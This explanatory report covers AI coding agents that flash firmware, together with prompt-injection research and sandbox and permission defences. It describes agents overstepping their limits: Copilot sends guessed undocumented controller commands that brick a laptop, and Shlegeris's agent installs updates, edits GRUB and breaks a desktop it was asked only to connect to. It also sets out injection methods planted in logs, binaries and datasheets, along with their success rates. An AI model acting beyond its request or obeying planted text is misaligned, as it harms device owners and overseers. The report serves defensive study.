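| The controller rejects invalid writes | Yes, if the check covers the command responsible |
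| The controller numbers its reads and writes separately | Probably not |

Copilot's guessing was the most direct cause, and the hardest to rule out in advance. If it hadn't guessed, it would have looked for the ordinary brightness control and, at worst, reported that it couldn't find one. An instruction not to send undocumented commands would have helped only if Copilot had kept following it through all four scripts, while the task remained unfinished.

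Microsoft says the flaw requires administrator rights, so an agent without them could not have triggered it. Asking a person to approve each script is less reliable than withholding those rights. The person would have seen a short Python program that looped through some numbers and sent each to a device, and that didn't mention erasing or flashing. Darcy, a security researcher, might have stopped it. Many owners would have approved the first script and, after seeing no apparent harm, approved the next three more quickly.

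Microsoft says in its statement that the loop can occur only when Secure Boot is off, but doesn't explain why. Secure Boot checks the software that starts a machine, not the commands that programs send afterwards, so any protection must be indirect. It might stop Linux from loading an unapproved driver, or make the boot firmware ignore the retired interface. Until Microsoft explains the connection, owners can rely less on Secure Boot than on withholding administrator rights from an agent.

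Darcy points out that many devices accept arbitrary writes only while someone holds down a button or connects two pins on the board, which a script cannot do. If empty messages did the damage, a simple length check in the controller might also have prevented it. Separate number ranges for read and write commands would probably not have helped here. Copilot would have needed to know where the writes began, and a script that sends commands without knowing what they do may well ignore the boundary.

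Any of several changes would therefore probably have kept the laptop working. The most useful would be a check in the controller, because it would also block similar mistakes by other agents, faulty scripts or tired engineers, whereas making one agent more careful would prevent only that agent's mistakes. Only Microsoft can add this check. Besides its updates, the company is rewriting the controller's firmware in the programming language Rust for newer business models.

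An owner of an older Surface can still withhold administrator rights from an agent, leave the debugging interface unloaded and keep Secure Boot on. An agent with administrator rights can load the interface itself, so leaving it unloaded protects the laptop only if the agent lacks those rights or doesn't try to load it.

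## Agents that rewrite a computer's boot firmware

A PC with ruined boot firmware can run again if its owner has a good copy of the firmware and can reach the chip that stores it. In August 2026, Doug Brown, who writes about old computers, used Claude to repair a fault in a PC's BIOS. The PC would not boot with Claude's first image, so Brown restored the original firmware with an external programmer. Claude's second image worked. Nobody has reported trying an external programmer on Darcy's Surface laptop.

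### The fault in the eMachines BIOS

Brown describes the repair on the blog Downtown Doug Brown. The PC had the motherboard of an eMachines EL1200, a cheap computer from 2008 that officially supports up to 2 GB of memory in each of its two slots. Brown installed 4 GB in each. Linux ran normally and memory tests found no errors, but pressing F2 to open the BIOS settings froze the machine. Brown tried several BIOS updates, then replaced one BIOS component with a newer version, and gave up in 2021.

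In 2026, Brown gave Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, a copy of the BIOS and a short description of the problem. A little over half an hour later, it returned an explanation and a patched image. It also corrected the description, predicting that the BIOS would freeze even with a single 4 GB stick, although that total was within the official limit. Brown tried this, and the BIOS froze. This was a useful test of the explanation because it required no change to the chip.

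The fault was in code that displays the size of each memory stick. To turn a number into text, the code divides it by 10 repeatedly and uses the remainders as digits. For individual sticks it used an instruction whose result has to fit in 8 bits, so it cannot exceed 255:

2,048 ÷ 10 = 204, remainder 8 (a 2 GB stick)

4,096 ÷ 10 = 409, remainder 6 (a 4 GB stick)

The second result is too large, so the processor raises an error and the BIOS freezes. Any stick of 2,560 MB or more would cause this. The line for total memory already used a 16-bit version of the instruction, which is why two 2 GB sticks caused no trouble. Claude fixed the problem by using the 16-bit version for the individual sticks too.

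### Why a verified image did not start

Brown wrote the image to the chip with flashrom, an open-source program for reading and writing flash chips. Flashrom erased the chip, wrote the new contents and reported them as verified. After the restart, the processor's fan turned, but the screen stayed dark.

Claude had packed the image incorrectly. The BIOS stores its parts one after another, and the faulty part was compressed. Claude put the repaired part back uncompressed, which took more space, and moved everything after it to make room. Three of the parts it moved must stay where they are unless the pointers to them are also changed. One of these is MEMINIT.BIN. If it prepares the memory, as its name suggests, the PC would have stopped long before it had anything to display.

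flashrom had no way to detect this. According to the manual for Brown's version, on Ubuntu Manpages, the program reads back the whole chip after writing and compares it with the file it was given. This does catch real failures. Joy (2018), in *reporting a failed verify*, posted an example to the flashrom mailing list, in which 126 of about 8.4 million bytes didn't match. The first bad byte was 10001110 where the file had 10001100. The extra 1 may simply be a bit that stayed erased, though a poor connection could also have caused a misreading.

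A successful verification therefore proves only that the bytes arrived, not that they make a working BIOS. Other checks would have covered more:

| Check | What it can show | Would it have exposed the first image? |
|---|---|---|
| flashrom's verification | The chip matches the file | No |
| Running the repaired code on a simulated processor | The division no longer fails | Probably not, since the error was elsewhere |
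| Comparing where each part begins in the old and new images | Whether anything has moved | Yes |
| Starting the PC | Whether the whole BIOS works | Yes, but only after erasing the old one |

Comparing the positions of the parts in a firmware image requires no hardware and carries no risk. An agent could do it every time it edits an image, and a harness could block flashing if a part has moved without explanation.

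### The second image

Brown told Claude what had happened, and Claude found its mistake within six minutes. Ten minutes after that, it had written a program to compress the repaired part in the format the BIOS uses, so no other part had to move.

This time Brown asked for more testing, because each recovery would be hard work. Claude wrote a simple emulator of the PC's processor and ran the repaired code on it with 8 GB of memory. It also checked that the BIOS's own decompression code could unpack the new part.

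The PC still couldn't start. Brown had a CH341A, a cheap USB programmer, and a clip that grips the chip's pins, but the programmer could not detect the chip and kept disconnecting. The board seemed to be drawing too much current from it, probably because the programmer was also powering other components through the chip's power pin. Brown got the programmer working by heating that pin with a soldering iron, lifting it off the board and sliding insulating tape underneath.

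Brown wrote the original BIOS back, soldered the pin down and started the PC. This confirmed that the board worked, so any failure after the next flash would come from the image. Brown then used the running PC to flash Claude's second image. After the flash, the BIOS settings opened and showed 8 GB.

Brown thinks finding the fault without Claude would probably have taken weeks. The case is strong evidence that a model can find and repair an error in compiled firmware without the source code. It also shows that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still make a fatal mistake in an unrelated step.

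Brown, not Claude, ran the command to flash the chip in both attempts. The command needed only administrator rights on the running PC, so a coding agent with those rights could have run it without Brown.

### About 18 attempts on an HP laptop

In another repair that month, a Reddit user called Reddit_2049 reported using Claude Code to unlock the BIOS of a used HP 15-dw1036ne laptop. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast unlocks and mods BIOS with Claude Code*, the user had found no published method for this model, and the laptop reported BIOS corruption if it detected any modification. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reports that producing a working image took about 18 flashing attempts.

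The owner supplied the analysis tools, saved a complete copy of the original firmware before changing anything, and had a CH341A programmer to write to the chip externally. Claude, mostly the Opus 4.8 model, analysed the saved copy, found the code to change and helped produce the modified images. TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* describes this as assistance rather than autonomous work. The modified firmware no longer enforces HP's signature check, which leaves the laptop permanently more exposed to malicious firmware.

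The new BIOS also displays 55 settings that HP had hidden, including one for GPS, which the laptop does not have. IlSoftware.it warns that other settings may write values that are invalid for this board. The owner published a script that repeats the whole process, but Tom's Hardware cautions that it may fail even on another 15-dw1036ne.

These reports are all based on one Reddit post. They don't include how many of the failed images left the laptop unable to start and how many only produced the corruption message. In either case, the owner could use the programmer to write another image.

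An earlier attempt went more smoothly. Hackaday's *ChatGPT patched a BIOS binary and it worked* (2025) reports that a hobbyist copied the BIOS of an FZ-A2 tablet with a CH341A programmer, asked ChatGPT to disable Secure Boot in it and wrote the result back. The tablet could then start a Linux installer, though with various bugs. Three machines are too few to estimate how often a model's first firmware image works, and people are more likely to publish successes than failures.

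### Recovering a chip from outside

The most detailed account of such a recovery, on quantum5.ca, involves no AI agent. The owner of a Framework Laptop 13 describes an official BIOS update that failed in August 2026. Framework, which promotes its laptops as repairable, had recommended the update by email. The updater froze with a garbled screen, and the laptop would not start again. Ars Technica's *Framework responds to complaints that BIOS update bricks Ryzen 7040 laptops* (2026) reports that the same version bricked several people's laptops, while others installed it successfully.

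Framework's support staff told the owner to buy a new main board, for at least CA$500, because the warranty had ended. The company later said it would replace boards confirmed to be affected, in or out of warranty. By then the owner had bought tools for US$20.41 and repaired the laptop at home, as follows:

1. Identify the chip and its voltage. The label led to a datasheet, which showed that the chip holds 32 MiB (about 33.6 million bytes) and runs at 1.8 volts.
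2. Measure the programmer's output before connecting it. The owner's CH341A put 4.8 volts on data pins that should have carried 3.3. The owner set it aside and used a faster model, the CH347, with an adapter that lowers its signals to 1.8 volts.
3. Connect to the chip. This one has no legs for a clip to grip, so the owner removed the laptop's memory and drive for safety and pressed a probe with spring-loaded pins onto the chip by hand.
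4. Read the chip several times and compare hashes. A hash is a kind of checksum that almost always changes if the file does. The first, fourth and fifth reads matched, so the owner kept that copy.
5. Write the replacement image, after checking that it is the right size and has the expected hash. This took less than a minute.
6. Verify by reading the chip again and comparing its hash with that of the image. They matched on the first try.

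The owner turned off flashrom's automatic verification during the write and verified separately, so that the probe didn't have to be held still for as long. A faster write would also shorten that time. Other Framework owners reported that the CH341A took about five minutes to read this chip and another five to write it. At that rate, the writing alone would take an hour and a half over 18 attempts.

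Matching reads are necessary but don't prove that a copy is good. A loose data wire can return all ones on every read, and those reads will match, so it is worth checking that the file contains recognisable firmware before relying on it.

Voltage is the main hazard for a beginner. The open-source firmware project coreboot warns that flashing this Framework board at 3.3 or 5 volts can damage it. In *HP Envy x360 15-fh0097nr*, a thread on a repair forum, an owner learns only after using a CH341A programmer that it was the wrong tool for a 1.8-volt chip. Another member explains that on AMD machines the chip connects directly to the processor, so the excess voltage can reach the processor too. Because the wrong voltage can destroy the board, an agent that guides someone through a recovery should ask for the marking on the chip and a measurement of the programmer's voltage before it suggests a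 command.

### Why the backup should come from the same machine

The Framework owner had no copy of the BIOS from before the update. Framework did not supply a plain image either, so the owner extracted one from the official update package with a third-party tool. The laptop started, but its BIOS settings had returned to their defaults, and its serial number and system identifier both read 1234567890.

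The chip evidently held data specific to that laptop as well as the code common to the model. The correct values may still be in the owner's copy of the damaged chip, but Framework has not published where to find them. Brown's recovery was easier because the backup came from the same board while it still worked.

Flashrom's *Info on laptops and EC* similarly advises people who experiment on laptops to make sure beforehand that the chip is removable or that a programmer can reach it, and then to save the old firmware on a medium that nothing can overwrite. An agent can make the backup file, but it cannot tell from a terminal whether a clip will fit or the programmer will detect the chip. Brown had used a clip successfully on an earlier project and found out only after the failure that it did not work on this board.

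### A computer that an agent updated without being asked

After its repair, the Framework laptop's firmware worked but could no longer find Linux, because its boot entry had disappeared. The owner selected the Linux bootloader's file by hand from a BIOS menu and then reinstalled the bootloader. This didn't require a hardware programmer, because only the boot configuration was missing.

In 2024, a simple agent written by Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, damaged a computer's boot configuration. The agent let Claude run commands on a laptop. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, Shlegeris asked the agent to open a secure connection to a desktop computer whose network address it did not know. The agent searched the network, found the computer and connected, and Shlegeris expected it to stop there.

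Instead, the agent examined the desktop's system and began installing updates, including a new Linux kernel. When the computer did not use the new kernel, the agent edited the configuration of GRUB, the bootloader that selects which kernel to start. It then restarted the computer, which no longer booted. Keys stored on the laptop had let the agent log in to the desktop without a password, and the account there had administrator rights.

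Shlegeris was following along and, out of amusement, let the agent continue. The request was only to connect, but the agent's general instructions may also have encouraged it to go further. According to a Slashdot reader who quotes them, the agent could install software without asking and was to carry on without help where possible.

The difference between the two kinds of damage largely determines who can repair it:

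| | Damaged boot configuration | Damaged boot firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | Usually in files on the disk, sometimes in the firmware's list of systems to start | In the flash chip on the main board |
| Usual sign | The maker's logo or BIOS menu still appears | A dark, frozen or garbled screen |
| Usual repair | Start from a USB drive, or choose a bootloader by hand, and correct the settings | Write the chip with an external programmer |
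| Cases | Shlegeris's desktop; the Framework laptop after its repair | The eMachines PC after Claude's first image; the Framework laptop after the failed update |

Shlegeris's computer was therefore probably not bricked in the way Darcy's laptop was, although the agent could not have undone the damage over the network in either case. The two cases are still similar, because the BIOS update on the Framework laptop also began with one ordinary command, `fwupdmgr update`. An agent that installs every available update without being asked could start a firmware update in the same session, and that update could fail even if the agent did nothing wrong.

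### Who can afford a failed image

Brown and the HP owner could risk flashing images that might not work because a failure took time and effort to fix but did not ruin the machine. Each had a copy of the original firmware stored elsewhere, a chip programmer, and physical access to the chip. Each could also keep working with Claude while the damaged machine was off. Brown's PC was close to scrap, so its loss would have mattered little.

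An agent working on a remote or sealed device may have the copy of the firmware but no other means of recovery. A controller at a distant site, or one sealed in resin by its maker, can have the same kind of flash chip as Brown's PC, but nobody can attach a clip to it. Unless the device has a built-in recovery copy, the agent can't install another image after one fails to start, so it can't make eighteen attempts, however quickly it can correct its mistakes.

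The agent also loses the information it needs to correct errors. Brown was in front of the PC and could tell Claude that the restart had failed. A remote device that fails to start stops responding, as it would after a power cut or a network fault. If the agent runs on the same device, the agent stops too.

The agent can still analyse a copy of such a device's firmware, repair it and test the result on another computer, which is most of what Claude did for Brown. It should not write the repaired firmware to the device until someone with a backup and a working hardware programmer can reach the chip.

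## Hostile instructions hidden in logs, documents and firmware

The damage described so far was accidental, but someone could also cause it deliberately by putting instructions where a coding agent will read them. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent reads a text as data but obeys part of it as an instruction. The user's request, the files an agent opens and the output of its tools all reach the model as text. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, point out that conventional security strictly separates instructions from data, whereas a language model processes both the same way.

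The attacker therefore only needs a way to put text into something the agent will read, and does not need access to the agent, the computer or the board.

### Where the text can enter

| What the agent reads | Who could put hostile text there |
|---|---|
| Serial console or debug-probe log | Whoever wrote the firmware, or anyone whose input the device logs |
| Datasheet | Anyone who can alter the copy that the agent finds |
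| Text inside a firmware file | Whoever built the file |
| Project instruction file | Anyone who can contribute to the project |
| Third-party tool | The tool's publisher |
| Expert notes, such as a skill file | The author of the notes, or anyone who can edit them |

Tools and skills can affect an agent that never uses them. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that when a harness connects to an MCP server, it passes the server's tool descriptions to the model, so hostile text in a description reaches the model before the agent has called any tool. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the name and description of every installed skill also enter the model's instructions before the user's first request. An engineer who installed a skill with notes on one board last year is therefore still exposed to it when working on another.

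A wrong number in a datasheet could be enough to do harm, even without a hidden command. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, including equipment datasheets, into structured records. Instructions hidden in the documents succeeded in 57.0% of trials. The most effective kind told the model to replace a true value with a false one. Across both hidden instructions and those added directly to the prompt, this kind worked in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% of trials on Claude Sonnet, the most resistant model. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. They did not test chip datasheets, but a false voltage limit in one could lead to a damaged board.

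Attackers already use some of these routes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on MCP servers and skills that the security vendor Ox Security flagged as suspicious. Ox found prompt injection or hostile tool descriptions in 22% of these servers and 26% of these skills.

Many attempts fail against recent models. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese news summary, describes a study of hidden text on GitHub. The study found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI. Most were developers' notes to their own agents, and 43 were attacks on other people's agents. The researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models. Four followed none of them, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model of the kind developers choose for bulk work, followed eight.

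### Commands planted in cloud logs

An agent that debugs a device reads the device's log and acts on what it finds. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what happens when someone has planted a command in the log. It used 42 log entries from cloud computing services, such as error reports and build output. Of these, 32 contained an attack and 10 contained only realistic errors. In April 2026, eight models investigated each entry five times under each of three sets of instructions. The test harness recorded the commands they issued without running them.

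The table shows how often the models issued the planted command word for word, and how often they issued any command that Shah's program classed as dangerous. In the first three columns of figures, the models had instructions that allowed them to investigate and fix problems. In the last, they had instructions to report their findings but not fix anything.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command, attack entries | Any dangerous command, harmless entries | Planted command, when told not to fix |
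|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack runs and in none of its 50 harmless runs, so the planted text evidently still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one. Llama issued them on 44% of the harmless entries, which makes it a risky choice for this work even without an attack.

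Attacks that looked like routine maintenance worked best. GPT-4o followed a command presented as the fix from a company procedure in all five trials, while a cruder attack failed in all five. Devstral's output justified a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution. Six of the eight models also issued commands that would have run an attacker's code on the machine.

Filters sold to detect prompt injection hardly helped. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the percentages don't reliably show how current agents would perform. The filters' weakness may last longer, because a planted repair instruction can look just like a real one.

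### Text planted in programs

Agents also read text inside compiled programs, as Claude did when it analysed the eMachines BIOS. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (May 2026), Crawford, Phillips and McClure tested whether such text could hide what a program does. They wrote four small programs in C and in each one planted text describing a different program. The agents examined the compiled files with Ghidra, which turns machine code back into something close to source code.

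Agents running on Qwen3-8B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B described the wrong program in all four cases. One of the programs prints "Hello, World!", but the agents reported that it prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The GPT-OSS-120B agent found the greeting in the program's printed text but disregarded it. Crawford and colleagues had developed the planted text using only the smaller model. They did not test leading commercial models or complicated programs, and they note that a person would easily spot such a long, pointless string.

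In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 other programs containing text meant to make the models propose an unsafe action. The models did so in 35 of 40 cases, but never with matching clean programs. Presenting the text separately and marking it as data reduced this to 15 cases. A check outside the model refused all 15 unsafe proposals and approved all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst. In a later test with different programs and real analysis tools, the models proposed no unsafe actions in 32 sessions, so the risk depends heavily on the set-up.

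Santos-Grueiro also found that cross-checking can fail because one planted falsehood can appear in the output of three analysis tools and look like three pieces of evidence. A rule that counted each tool separately accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. When it grouped findings from the same source, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones. An agent examining firmware would similarly gain little from reading the same text with a second tool, but running the code on an emulator could provide independent evidence.

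### No published test on a serial console or debug probe

LogJack tested cloud logs, and both program studies tested ordinary programs rather than firmware. No published study appears to have tested prompt injection through serial output or a debug probe.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *mcu-rtt-debugger* (2026), an automated audit, examines a skill that reads a microcontroller's log through a probe. It warns that the skill passes the log to the agent without cleaning it or marking where it begins and ends, so malicious firmware could insert instructions, but it still rates the skill as safe. The closest experiment involving physical devices may be *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which added hostile text to a robot's observations, as if its camera had read a sign or a label.

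The attack would probably also work through device logs. In LogJack's scenario, an attacker only has to cause an error whose message repeats the attacker's input. A device that logs the names of nearby wireless networks likewise repeats text chosen by strangers. The agent may also have the tools to do harm. *jlink-mcp*, an MCP server for debug probes, lets an agent read a device's log, flash the device, erase its entire flash memory and send raw commands to the probe.

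The exposure varies by device, however. An attacker has few ways to reach the console of a board that has no network connection and runs only its developer's own code. A device of unknown origin sent in for repair is a greater risk.

### Why a successful attack would cost more

Erasing a PC's disk and reinstalling the operating system usually removes malicious software. Malicious boot firmware survives this, and even replacement of the disk, because it is stored on a separate chip. It also runs before the operating system, so it can alter the new installation as it loads. Removing it may require an external programming device, since the firmware could block an ordinary update or falsely report that the update succeeded. A malicious bootloader on a microcontroller could similarly reject every repair sent through it.

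A manufacturer's agent could spread the damage much further. Manufacturers often sign their firmware, and devices then install any image with a valid signature. The signature shows who released the image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is harmless. If planted text leads an agent to add a flaw before the image is signed, the attacker doesn't need the signing key, and one update can carry the flaw to a whole fleet.

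Testing might not catch such a flaw. HardSecBench showed that models often write code that works but lacks security protections, so a deliberate flaw could look much like an ordinary mistake. This risk is inferred from how firmware is stored and updated, not from a recorded attack on a coding agent.

### Giving each agent only the authority it needs

If a model may obey hostile text, the harness can limit what it is able to do afterwards. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe a system called CapScope that sets new limits for every session:

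1. Before the agent opens any files, a separate call to a model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary program code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed maximum for the session.
3. A coordinating agent divides the work among other agents, and each one receives only the permissions for its part.
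4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, and blocks any call they don't cover.

Suppose one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. If the test output contains a planted instruction to change a file, the agent that reads it can't comply because it has no permission to edit. The instruction can't extend the agent's permissions either, because they are stored where the model can't change them.

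Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with hostile text in one of five places, such as the project's instruction file or the test output. Every run used Qwen3.5-Flash, with 75 runs for each kind of limit.

| Limits on the agents | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
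| One set of permissions per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks relied on ordinary actions, such as editing a project file. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, but the harness stopped nearly all of these attempts. The three successful attacks all came through the project's instruction file.

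CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agents with no limits and took more than twice as long on average. In two of its seven failed runs, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the code that needed repair. Three others had working code at the end but ran out of time. Every run contained an attack, and some of the delay came from agents repeatedly trying blocked actions, so the study doesn't show how much CapScope would slow ordinary work.

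### When the task includes flashing

In firmware work, CapScope's approach could let one agent read the console and another flash the board. A hostile log entry then couldn't make the agent reading it erase the chip. This separation is hard to maintain because the log is usually needed to decide what to flash next. The agent that reads the log has to report to the others, and its report may pass on the planted instruction. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can influence the subtasks that a coordinating agent assigns.

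Permission to flash firmware also covers harmful images. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a heater's temperature reading, and a planted log entry recommends raising the heater's limit as part of the fix. Both changes belong in the same source file, and the user has asked the agent to flash the result. Every action is within the agent's authority, so the harness allows the dangerous change along with the repair.

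Permission to build can also be too broad. A build command runs the project's own scripts, and a hostile script could start the flashing program without making a tool call for the harness to check. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend running allowed commands in a sandbox. Narrower permissions would help too, such as allowing an agent to flash only one named board and never its bootloader. A command gate could enforce such rules, but it could not check whether the user wanted the new temperature limit.

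If a device's log is untrusted, splitting the work into two sessions is probably safer. In the first, the agent reads the log and proposes a repair but cannot flash the device. Telling the agent not to carry out fixes may also help, since in LogJack this instruction reduced obedience to planted commands to below 2% in seven of the eight models. A person then compares the proposed code with the original request before a second session builds and flashes it. This process loses much of the automatic cycle's speed and still depends on the person noticing one changed number.

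## Sandboxes, permissions and expendable hardware

Most harnesses can limit an agent with a sandbox and an approval mode. The sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. The approval mode sets which actions must wait for approval from a person or a second model. Harness makers designed both mainly for files and networks, so an engineer who wants an agent to flash a board usually has to make an exception to these limits.

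### What the sandboxes restrict

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. It can contact only approved internet domains, but it can read almost everything on the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar sandbox for Codex, with stricter defaults.

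| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Approved domains only | None |
| Who reviews risky actions by default | A second model on Pro, Max and Team plans | The user |
| Windows, without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |
| Option that stops approval prompts | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--ask-for-approval never` |
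| Option that removes approval and sandbox together | None needed, unless the user has turned the sandbox on | `--yolo` |

By default, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files freely if the project folder is under version control, and giving it read-only access if it isn't. That rule is sensible for files, but an attached board has no version history to restore.

### Why flashing a board needs an exception

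On Linux, a serial port or USB probe appears as a file in the folder `/dev`. Codex's Linux sandbox gives commands a minimal version of that folder, according to OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): mount /dev in bwrap sandbox (#12081)*. The change restored standard items that many programs need, such as the source of random numbers. These don't include a board's port, for example `/dev/ttyUSB0`, so a flashing program in the sandbox can't find the board. Claude Code's sandbox uses the same Linux isolation program and probably hides the port too.

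For hardware sessions, Daniel Vaughan recommends full-access mode, which exposes the whole computer so that the agent can reach one port. OpenAI does not allow that mode in its own deployment of Codex. In Vaughan's more cautious alternative, the agent proposes each flash command and waits for approval. His sample settings use different option names from OpenAI's documentation, so anyone who copies them should check which mode the agent is in.

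A narrower exception lets one program run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a list of excluded commands for this, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes similar rules for Codex. Excluding the flashing program itself is fairly narrow, but excluding `make flash` lets the agent run anything with the user's full access, because the agent can edit the project file that defines the command. Anthropic warns about exclusions of this kind.

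MCP servers on the user's computer run outside Claude Code's sandbox, so a server that operates a debug probe can erase a chip even when the sandbox is on. Codex always asks the user before calling an MCP tool labelled as destructive, but this helps only if the server's author has labelled the erase function that way.

### One call from script to controller

Suppose an agent on a Surface laptop writes a script called `dim.py`, like the ones that disabled Darcy's machine, and asks to run it.

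| Step | What a control could see | Control at that point |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes `dim.py` | The full source code | A person or model that reads the code |
| The agent runs `python3 dim.py` | The name of a file | Approval prompts and rules about commands |
| The script opens `/dev/surface/aggregator` | Which device, and which user's account | The sandbox and the operating system's permissions |
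| The script sends a request to the driver | The operation number and 40 bytes of data | The driver, or a command gate in its place |
| The driver sends the command on | The category and command ID | The controller's firmware |

The approval prompt appears at the step that shows the user the least about what the agent will do. A user who approves the command to run the script also approves everything in it, including a loop that sends unknown commands to the controller.

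In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found the same weakness. In 52 of them, a filter failed because it checked a command's text instead of its effect. In 77, the agent used a shell command to get past a rule that covered only the harness's built-in tools. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often filters fail. But the same problem applies to hardware, because a rule that blocks the program `flashrom` will not match a Python script that writes to the same chip.

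Rules that allow commands can cause more trouble than rules that miss them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users had a rule in June 2026 that allowed any command starting with `python` or a similar interpreter. If the sandbox stops `dim.py` from opening the device, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox. Outside auto mode, such a rule approves the retry without prompting the user. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off, while auto mode ignores such broad rules and has the second model review the retry.

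Once the script has opened the device, general-purpose controls can do little. Linux can filter a program's requests by operation number, but every command on the Surface uses the same number, and the filter cannot read the 40 bytes that distinguish the commands. The operating system can therefore allow or deny access to the device as a whole, but it cannot allow only the harmless commands.

### Limiting the agent's account

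An ordinary user account closes most of the dangerous routes, because Linux normally reserves them for an administrator.

| Interface | What it reaches | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|
| `/dev/mem` and raw input/output ports | Hardware registers, often including those of the BIOS chip | Administrator |
| The embedded controller's debugging file | The controller's registers | Administrator |
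| UEFI variables | Start-up settings | Anyone can read many of them; only an administrator can change them |
| `/dev/i2c-0` and similar | Chips on the computer's own I2C buses | Administrator, or members of a special group |
| `/dev/ttyUSB0` and similar | Boards and instruments on USB serial links | Members of a group, often called `dialout` |

Passwordless `sudo` undoes all of this. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start with approval prompts switched off if it is run as the administrator, but an ordinary account with passwordless `sudo` would pass that check.

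Some Linux distributions also turn on a kernel restriction called lockdown when Secure Boot is on. It blocks raw memory access and unsigned drivers, even for an administrator. It doesn't necessarily block access to a signed driver's device file, which the Surface scripts used to reach the controller.

The `dialout` group is too broad for a laboratory because it gives the agent access to every serial port, including any that control other equipment, such as a pump. It is safer to run the agent under a separate account, with a device rule that gives this account access to one board, identified by its USB serial number. Many cheap USB serial chips have no unique number, so the rule has to specify the physical socket instead. Some boards also appear as a different USB device while their bootloader is running. If the rule omits this second identity, flashing will fail partway through, and users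 may be tempted to fix it by allowing access to every device.

Moving the agent to another machine protects the engineer's own computer more fully. Of the options it compares, Anthropic describes a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, as the strongest separation. It also says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. The engineer can connect a single USB board to a virtual machine without exposing the real computer's embedded controller or BIOS chip. A container, a lighter form of isolation, shares the real computer's kernel, so its protection depends heavily on which device files the engineer passes in.

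A cheap separate computer for the bench serves the same purpose with less configuration. The worst an agent can then do locally is ruin that computer and whatever is plugged into it. The computer should hold no login keys for other machines, since Shlegeris's agent used such keys to get into his desktop.

None of these measures checks what the agent sends through the port it is allowed to use, so an agent with access to only one board can still erase that board.

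### AgentTrust and AgentWall

Runtime interceptors are programs that inspect each action an agent proposes and allow it, block it or refer it to someone. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one with 170 rules. Before applying them, it undoes simple disguises, such as a command that stores the word `rm` in a variable and then runs the variable. An optional second stage has a language model check any action the rules have not blocked.

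Yang tested it on 300 scenarios written during its development and on 630 broader ones. The counts below follow from the published error rates.

| Test | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, rules only | 7 of 129 (5.4%) | 3 of 133 (2.3%) |
| 300 scenarios, rules and model | 1 of 129 (0.8%) | 12 of 133 (9.0%) |
| 630 scenarios, rules only | 22 of 344 (6.4%) | 4 of 188 (2.1%) |
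| 630 scenarios, rules and model | 1 of 344 (0.3%) | 9 of 188 (4.8%) |

When a scenario in the second set exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario, as the paper explains. The set is therefore not a clean test of new cases, and error rates on unfamiliar commands are probably higher than reported.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports a much smaller test of a similar program, which made the expected decision in 13 of 14 cases. In the other case, it blocked a deletion when it should have asked the user. The program can also limit how often an agent acts, and in the test it refused every call after the thirtieth in a minute. That would slow an agent that sent hardware commands one at a time, but a script that loops through a hundred commands counts as one call.

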